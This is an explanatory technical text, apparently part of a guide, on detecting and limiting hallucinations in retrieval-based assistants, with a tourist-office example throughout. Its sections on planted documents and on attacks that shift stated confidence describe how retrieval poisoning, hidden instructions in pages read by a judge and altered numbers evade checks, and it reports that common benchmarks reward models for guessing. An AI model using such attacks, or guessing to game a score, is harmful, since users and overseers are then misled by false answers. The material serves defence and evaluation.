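GPT-6 Sol costs more than 100 times as much as Perplexity Decider for the same balanced accuracy, but it misses far fewer hallucinations. It might suit a hospital, where a false statement about a dose is worse than a false alarm, while a tourist office may prefer the cheaper model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a similar difference on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev and the large model GPT-6 Astra were within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%.

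A cascade can reduce the cost. Do Rosario and Atef accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to Astra, which cut the cost from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with about the same accuracy. But sending a similar share of claims at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Liu and colleagues had better results with a cascade of only decision models, which reached 84.6% on the RAGTruth answers, two points more than its best member, at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

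Probes can also check answers against sources. The tourist office can't read its assistant's activations, but in *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoid this problem by using a second, open model as an observer. The observer is given the sources, the question and the finished answer, and a probe on its activations estimates whether the answer contains unsupported material. Given one hallucinated and one sound answer from RAGTruth, the best probe scored the hallucinated one higher 89% of the time, compared with 73% for asking the same observer directly. The probe took about 0.2 seconds per answer. The probe was trained on other RAGTruth answers, so it may do worse on different material.

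Many checkers often miss small errors in copied text. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers and found that they rely heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely matched the source's wording. They also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source. If the assistant copied the leaflet but changed 40 metres to 14, a checker could easily miss the error.

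### Faithful but false

The check measures faithfulness, which means agreement with the source, rather than truth. Even a perfect checker would therefore pass a false claim if the source contained it. If a misprint in the leaflet made the footbridge 400 metres long, the check would approve that length. It would also remove the date 1931 even if the bridge opened that year.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) judges each claim twice, once for whether it could have come from the supplied text and once for whether it is correct. Some models may follow the text closely but have poor general knowledge, and others the reverse. A guardrail that has only the supplied text, such as a tourist office's leaflet, can't check whether a claim is correct, so someone at the office has to keep the leaflet accurate.

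### Planted documents

The check doesn't verify the sources themselves, so anyone who can change a source can get a falsehood approved. An answer that repeats a planted passage scores well because it is faithful to that passage. The risk is greatest in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a large collection for passages to give the model. Giri and colleagues cite earlier research in which planting five malicious passages per question in a collection of millions made attacks succeed about 90% of the time.

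Giri and colleagues built a detector that combines three signals into a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the documents entail the answer, C how well the documents agree with one another, and P how likely it is that someone has tampered with them. Because P has a weight of only 0.25, even obvious tampering can leave the score above the threshold of 0.5. If P exceeds 0.7, the system therefore multiplies the score by a further factor:

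d = 1 − 0.4(P − 0.7) / 0.3

With T = 0.59 and P = 0.9, d is 0.73 and the final score is 0.43, so the system flags the answer.

The researchers ran the same 50 questions twice, once with clean documents and once with 30% of them altered. Fifteen of the 100 cases had an altered source document. The entailment signal alone caught none of these, while the full detector caught six, with no false alarms. In separate tests of each kind of alteration, the full detector caught all 15 documents with added instructions, eight with an added contradiction and three with misleading qualifications. It caught none in which a name or number had been changed. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because a changed number looks like any other number.

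A second source can sometimes expose the change. In a test with 40 rules for writing secure software, the detector caught 58% of altered names and values, apparently because they contradicted other rules. But about 70% of its flags in that test were wrong. The detector also added almost 15 seconds per answer because it ran many entailment comparisons on an ordinary processor.

Controlling the sources is therefore more dependable than detection. The tourist office could check answers only against documents that its own staff maintain, limit who can edit them and keep a record of changes. It could accept the café's website as a source for the café's opening hours, but not for its claim to serve the best cake in town. If the judge is a language model, it also reads any text planted in outside pages, and hidden instructions there might influence its verdict.

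### Missing sources, omissions and shared mistakes

Many questions have no source to check against. A judge model can then use what it learned in training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol detected statements that contradicted known facts with a balanced accuracy of 81.6%. This helps with well-known subjects, but the judge probably has no more information about a small town's footbridge than the assistant does. Other methods estimate uncertainty without a source, for example by asking the model the same question several times.

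A checker that judges passages separately will also reject correct claims that need evidence from several of them. For example, one page might state that the footbridge opened in the same year as the town hall, and another might give the town hall's year. Neither page alone establishes when the footbridge opened. Godbole and Jia measured this problem by making a checker read long documents in chunks of about 500 words. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk. In 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims changed from supported to unsupported. A judge that can read the whole document avoids the problem.

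The check also misses what an answer leaves out. If the footbridge is closed for repairs, an answer that gives only its length and its deck passes every test, but the visitor still walks there for nothing. Santillana could measure such omissions because the race data provided a complete list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, 89% of Grok 4.3's claims were correct, the highest share of any model, but they covered only 46% of those facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct less often, in 82% of its claims, but covered 84% of the facts. The gap depended on the language, since Grok also covered 84% in English. Average coverage across five models fell from 60% to 47% when they were told to include every fact. Few subjects have a complete list of facts, but the tourist office could keep a short list of notices, such as closures, that an answer must mention.

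Finally, the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors. A model grading a less accurate one tended to overrate it, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared.

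Those questions tested knowledge, and having a document to read should reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. Jev and Astra both misjudged 66 of Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 66 claims may simply be hard or mislabelled. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between decision models and large general-purpose models from different companies.

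Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. In Kim's comparison, two models from the same company were 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer, after accounting for their accuracy. The tourist office would learn more if a staff member compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with the leaflet.

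## Estimating when the model is likely to be wrong

When no source gives the footbridge's date, an uncertainty estimate can still indicate how likely the model's answer of 1931 is to be wrong. The estimate is based on signs from the model itself, such as low probabilities or answers that change between attempts. On factual questions with one right answer, the best estimates assign more confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one about 80% to 90% of the time. They do worse on open-ended and ambiguous questions, and they miss errors that the model makes every time.

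### Why answers vary

Suppose the assistant answers the footbridge question twice, first with "It opened in 1931" and then with "The bridge dates from 1931". Only the wording differs, which is no reason for doubt. If the second answer is instead "It opened in 1913", at least one answer is wrong.

Even when a model's answers differ in meaning, it doesn't always lack a fact. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates three situations. The footbridge has one opening date, so different dates suggest missing knowledge, and the assistant should abstain or search. A request to name one of the town's cafés has several right answers, so variation is harmless. A question about "the bridge" in a town with three bridges is ambiguous, and the assistant should ask which one the visitor means. Most uncertainty estimates combine these three cases into a single number.

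### Token entropy and stated confidence

The cheapest estimates use the probabilities that the model computes for each token. Entropy measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For the assistant's footbridge probabilities (30% for 1931, 25% for 1932 and 10% for 1913), the entropy is about 2.0 nats if seven other years share the rest equally. If 1931 had 99% and one other year had 1%, the entropy would be 0.06 nats.

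To score a whole answer, the software usually averages the entropy over all tokens. This needs no extra model calls, but the average can be low even when the model is uncertain about one token, such as a year. In a six-token sentence where only the year is uncertain, the average falls to 0.33. The average can also rise because the model has several ways to phrase the same fact.

Some companies don't release their models' token probabilities. A developer can run the answer through an open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from the original model's.

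A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and takes a few extra tokens, or one extra call if the question comes after the answer. But the percentage is also generated text, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) notes that it may reflect habits from training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. Models also tend to round. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

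### Agreement and semantic entropy

When the system asks the same question several times, self-consistency measures how often the answers agree:

agreement = (1/K) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = â]

K is the number of answers, â is the most common one, and the bracket is 1 if answer aᵢ matches â and 0 otherwise. If the assistant answers 1931 seven times, 1932 twice and 1913 once, the agreement is 0.7.

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences. A variant called Deg compares every pair of answers, often with an entailment model, and gives each pair a similarity sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1:

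uncertainty = 1 − (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

If answers with the same year have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the example gives 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46.

Semantic entropy also compares meanings. Its best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in Nature. The system first samples several answers, ten in their main experiments. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups:

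SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, so calculating it requires token probabilities. A "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, the discrete version gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats. The result ranges from 0, when all ten answers fall into one group, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 in the example.

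The result depends on how strictly the system groups answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television company launched its digital service. One answer gave only the year and two gave the full date, so the method grouped the year-only answer separately from the full dates and wrongly flagged the answer.

The entropy also depends on the temperature. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to 1. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35, although the model itself has not changed. At a temperature of zero, the answers would all be the same, so the entropy would always be 0.

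Semantic entropy requires a lot of computation. Generating ten samples plus the answer shown to the user takes eleven model calls instead of one, and grouping the samples takes 18 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that requires much less computation. Using fewer samples also helps but makes chance agreement more likely. If the assistant has a 70% chance of answering 1931, five samples will all be 1931 about 17% of the time, and ten about 3%.

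### Probes and training

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, much as the probe in Anthropic's filter predicts harm. The developer samples many answers to train the probe, but using it takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains.

Probes can fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier, trained directly on whether answers were right, did worse when the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes can improve calibration on familiar tasks, but that the gains don't reliably carry over to code and factual questions from outside the training data.

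A developer can also train the model to express doubt. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, first tests the model on questions with known answers. It adds a phrase of certainty to the examples the model got right and a phrase of uncertainty to those it got wrong, then trains the model on them. In use, this adds only a few tokens to each answer. However, the labels reflect what the model could answer at the time, so they may go out of date when the developer trains it on new facts.

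Newer methods train the model to give a number. A suitable loss is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

L = (c − y)²

If the model states confidence c and is right with probability p, its expected loss is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when it states its true chance of being right (c = p). For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 30% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57.

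*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model by rewarding justified confidence and penalising overconfident errors. Before this training, the model stated a confidence above 70% for most of its errors. Afterwards, these high-confidence errors nearly disappeared, even on Natural Questions, the hardest test set, although some errors with moderate confidence remained. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a reasoning model to give one numerical estimate before reasoning of whether it can solve the question, and another afterwards of whether its answer is right.

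| Estimate | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or one call | Text |
| Agreement | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons | Text |
| Semantic entropy | About ten full answers, plus entailment checks | Text, or token probabilities for the standard version |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Activations |
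| Training to express doubt | A few tokens after training | Permission to train the model |

### AUROC and calibration error

One of the main properties researchers test in a confidence estimate is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

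Expected calibration error measures whether the numbers can serve as probabilities. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 60% for the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, and the AUROC is 0.61. If the developer recalibrates by replacing every 90% with 75% and every 60% with 55%, the calibration error falls to zero on these questions. But the AUROC stays at 0.61 because the order of the answers hasn't changed, so the confidence estimates are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

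### Results on short answers

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 estimates on trivia, mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Deg and a related measure of agreement did best overall, but results varied by task.

*Why Don't You Know?* shows how much the type of question affects how well these estimates work. It uses 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several and one too ambiguous to answer. The table shows the AUROC of four estimates for two of the five models. For the last column, an estimate also had to give low confidence to any answer to an ambiguous question.

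| Model and estimate | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, token entropy | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Deg | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, token entropy | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
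| GPT-4.1, Deg | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1, semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1's stated confidence has the best score, but that score is imprecise because the model got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong. Every estimate did much worse on both models when questions had several right answers. If the town has five cafés and the assistant names each equally often, the semantic entropy is ln 5, or 1.6 nats. That is twice the 0.80 nats in the footbridge example, although every café is a right answer. Scores fell less for two smaller models, which may have learned only one right answer to each question and repeated it.

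Ambiguity made the models' uncertainty look low, because they usually picked one interpretation and answered consistently. They asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases. If the assistant always assumes that "the bridge" means the footbridge, repeated sampling won't reveal that the user may have meant another bridge.

Semantic entropy isn't always worth the extra computation. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on five sets of short questions, where token entropy averaged 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.75. On programming tasks, semantic entropy was clearly better, at 0.85 against 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues also found a clear advantage in 2024, with 0.79 for semantic entropy against 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. They asked for full sentences, which can be phrased in more ways, and this may explain semantic entropy's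 advantage in their study.

### Results on reasoning models

Each sample from a reasoning model takes a lot of computation because it includes a long chain of reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence, agreement and the average of the two, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. The table gives the AUROC.

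| Estimate | Answers sampled | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two answers worked better than using either signal alone across eight. If both answers are 1931, with stated confidences of 80% and 70%, the agreement is 1 and the average confidence is 0.75, so the combined score is their average, 0.875. If the second answer is 1913, the agreement falls to 0.5. The method then picks an answer at random. If it picks 1931, the combined score is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. The exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both signals counted.

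Whether agreement or stated confidence works better alone may depend on the model and the questions. *Why Don't You Know?* also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using a score that is 0 if an estimate orders answers no better than chance and 1 if it puts all the wrong answers last. On single-answer questions, the best agreement measure scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.6, while stated confidence scored 0.63 and 0.48. When all three types of question were mixed, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.54 and 0.42 against 0.39 and 0.28.

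The evidence on whether reasoning improves calibration is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* found that longer reasoning inflated stated confidence, but it controlled the length through prompt instructions, which differs from comparing models trained to reason. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found overconfidence in models that process images, and suggests that reasoning can lead to a firm conclusion even when the image is unclear.

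Models can also be underconfident. In one part of a test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, their stated confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. These confidence scores were useful for ranking actions but needed recalibration to be used as probabilities.

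### Results on long answers

Long answers are harder to score because one answer can contain both true and false claims. Two descriptions of the footbridge may also differ because one covers its length and the other its history. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, therefore scored each claim separately. A simple method worked about as well as any. It samples m further answers y₁ to y_m and averages the probability that each one entails the claim s:

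confidence(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(yⱼ entails s)

If seven of ten new descriptions clearly state that the bridge has an oak deck and the others don't mention it, the claim scores about 0.7. The researchers tested five models on biographies and on scientific and geographical facts. The best method for each combination of model and subject reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Scoring whole sentences was less accurate, reaching at most 0.72. Using more than five samples barely improved the results. Calibration was poor, with errors rarely below 0.1.

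For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions and compared several new answers to each question. In Bouchard's tests, methods of this kind scored only 0.56 to 0.65 on individual claims. One reason is that a small claim can lead to a question with several right answers. If the claim is that a comedian was also an actor, correct answers to a question about her profession could include "comedian", "writer" and "actor".

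One advantage of separate questions is that they take a claim out of its context. *IUQ* (2026) found that models sometimes invent facts to stay consistent with what they have already written. After writing that the bridge opened in 1931, for example, the assistant may name that year's mayor as the person who opened it.

### Consistent mistakes

Methods that rely on agreement can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. If the assistant says ten times that the bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1932, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten right answers. This might happen if a popular website had the wrong year and the model learned it in training.

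Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). (The term can be confusing, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that the model gives to every rewording of a question.)

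Confident mistakes are common in some tests. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a significant share of hallucinations came with high certainty even when the model had learned the right answer. *HACK* (2025) checked whether the sampling temperature was responsible. The Mistral models it tested produced confident hallucinations at a temperature of 1 and even more at 0.5, as expected if a lower temperature makes answers more uniform.

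Rewording the question can expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes cases where a model answers the original question wrongly but gets at least one rewording right. The tourist office's system could ask the model when the footbridge opened, in which year people first crossed it and how old it is. Conflicting answers would be a reason for doubt that repeating the same question ten times might not reveal. Rewording doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong date every time. To find out how often that happens, staff could check a sample of the unanimous answers against the town archive.

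### Confidence under attack

An attacker can also try to change the estimate. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered prompts to make models state less confidence. This cut average confidence by up to 30% and, in the worst case, changed all the originally correct answers. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse. They mainly tested two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

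Lowering confidence could make a system withhold good answers or send staff many needless questions. Raising it would be more dangerous, because a false answer might then not trigger the fallback. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test this. They also cite earlier work on attacks against token probabilities, so switching to those estimates may not solve the problem.

Agreement between samples can be misleading when the assistant reads outside pages. If someone plants a false date on a page, all ten samples may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of 0 even though the date is wrong.

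Other researchers have used uncertainty to detect attacks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measured how entropy changed inside three models as they processed harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best measure had an average AUROC of 0.941. However, entropy tended to fall for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma, so a developer would need labelled examples for each model. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate. *TERM* (2026) found that a related signal fluctuates on harmless prompts too, and uses it to adjust a defence gradually rather than to decide whether to refuse.

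Simpler signals have done badly. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluently worded adversarial prompts, including 346 (11.5%) that were successful jailbreaks. One of the four attempts at autonomous research by AI described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) began with the idea that jailbreaks might make a model's answers inconsistent and so raise their semantic entropy. It ended up investigating why the method failed, and the suspected reason was that the answers were often nearly identical.

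Uncertainty estimates also don't show whether an answer is harmful. If the assistant wrote the rude verse about the mayor ten times, the verses would probably all differ, but so would ten polite verses about the footbridge. If someone asked where the mayor goes walking on Sundays and the model had learned the route, all ten answers would agree and the estimate would show no problem. These estimates can reveal inconsistent answers, but they can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

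## Setting the threshold and choosing a fallback

An uncertainty estimate helps only if the system acts on it. If the tourist office's assistant answers 1931 in seven out of ten attempts, the developer has to decide whether 70% confidence is enough to show a visitor that date, and what the system should do if it isn't. The developer can base the threshold on how much harm a wrong answer would do, or on how many wrong answers are acceptable. Both methods work for ordinary questions, but an attacker can undermine either.

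### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

q − (1 − q) · t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the confidence q is greater than t, so the system should answer above a confidence of t and abstain below it. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. An answer with 80% confidence is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and one with 70% confidence is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Under this rule, the assistant should not give the date 1931.

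The developer sets the threshold by comparing the harm a wrong answer does with the good a right answer does. If the harm is L times the good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). Getting the wrong year for a footbridge does a visitor little harm, so L might be 1 and the threshold 50%. But a visitor who gets the wrong time for the last bus may have to walk home, so L might be 9 and the threshold 90%. One assistant may therefore need different thresholds for different subjects.

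The rule also assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated. If answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right only 60% of the time, each one is worth −0.6 points on average rather than the expected +0.2.

### Why many tests reward guessing

A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else doesn't penalise errors, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that this kind of scoring makes hallucinations persist after training. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

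Kalai and colleagues also explained where many of the wrong guesses come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. The researchers derived a lower limit on the hallucination rate for such facts after the first stage of training. The limit is roughly the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because many one-off facts suggest that many others are missing altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening date of a small town's footbridge, printed once in a local newsletter, is probably a fact of this kind. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. A model can still avoid hallucinating by learning to abstain.

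As a remedy, they proposed adding a stated penalty to each question in existing benchmarks, using the t/(1 − t) rule. (At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, which the paper misprints as 2.) A follow-up article in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. The last column shows the published results rescored with a penalty of 3.

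| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.46 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.10 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining.

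The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61% but, at a penalty of 1, raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

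This is strong evidence that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the models' behaviour comes from developers training for those tests. The article also concedes that real users rarely state a threshold. Stating one doesn't make a model calibrated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

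### Training a model to follow a threshold

Kalai and colleagues suggested that a single model could do well at every threshold if the question states it. The first attempt to train such a model failed because the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attributed this to the training arithmetic, a simpler explanation than some researchers' conclusion that one model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

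The failed attempt used GRPO, a common training method in which the model answers the same question several times. GRPO gives each answer an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and σ is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and σ is 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by σ removes the effect of the penalty's size, so the model can't learn that one threshold is stricter than the other. Some of the difference between penalties remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

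The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example become ±1 and ±5. Questions with high thresholds could then dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales down their rewards. It multiplies the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, which keeps the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile the same.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore respond to different thresholds, but 81% is well short of the 90% specified in the prompt, so a developer who needs 90% still has to measure the model's actual accuracy.

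*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the threshold out of the prompt. The model states its confidence, and the software abstains if that confidence is below t. The training reward is averaged over all possible thresholds. If every threshold counts equally, this amounts to the squared-error loss that other researchers use to train calibrated confidence, so the stated confidence can be used with any threshold. The tourist office could then change its threshold for bus times without retraining the model.

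A developer can also reward a model for answering "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

### Reading the error-coverage curve

The developer can test thresholds on questions with known answers, whatever the source of the confidence scores. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and should lower the error rate among those answers. A curve of error rate against coverage shows the trade-offs. The table gives five points on such a curve for 999 questions to the tourist office (the numbers are invented).

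| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% | 199 |
| 0.50 | 850 | 110 | 85% | 12.9% | 410 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 56 | 70% | 8.0% | 476 |
| 0.78 | 670 | 49 | 67% | 7.3% | 474 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 50% | 4.0% | 420 |

The least certain answers can be wrong far more often than the average error rate suggests. At a threshold of 0.50, 12.9% of all answers are wrong, but lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 adds 150 answers, of which 54 (36%) are wrong. With a penalty of 3, extra answers raise the score only if fewer than 25% of them are wrong, so this change lowers the score by 66 points.

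The shape of the curve shows how useful the uncertainty estimate is. If the error rate stays near 20% at every coverage, the estimate is no better than choosing questions at random. If the error rate falls at first, then levels off above zero, the remaining errors are probably ones the model makes with confidence, and a higher threshold won't remove them. Small bumps at the low-coverage end mean little because there are few answers there.

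Even a perfect estimate has to withhold some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a model is wrong at a rate μ and the limit among delivered answers is α, the system must abstain on at least this share of questions:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

This assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong and that the system withholds only wrong ones. With an error rate of 24% and a limit of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is 15.6%. The tourist office's model is wrong 20% of the time, so it would have to abstain on at least 15.8% of questions to meet a 5% limit. The table shows that in practice it would have to abstain far more often. When it abstains on a third of the questions, most of the answers it withholds are right, and its error rate is still 7.3%.

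### Limiting wrong answers with conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on past questions may have done so partly by luck. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for setting thresholds, allows for this. The developer picks a limit α, runs the system on n questions with known answers and counts the wrong answers W that each threshold would let through. The method chooses the lowest threshold at which this and every higher threshold satisfy:

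(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, W + 1 can be at most 50, so the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. In the table, a threshold of 0.75 lets through 56, which is too many, while 0.78 lets through exactly 49.

The extra 1 stands for the next question, which the method assumes will get a wrong answer. If that question comes from the same source as the other 999, any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. At most 50 of them get a wrong answer, so the chance that the new one does is at most 5%. This holds however the model works and whether or not its confidence is calibrated. A poor confidence estimate only makes the system abstain more. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the first use of the method to keep a model's hallucination rate below a chosen limit.

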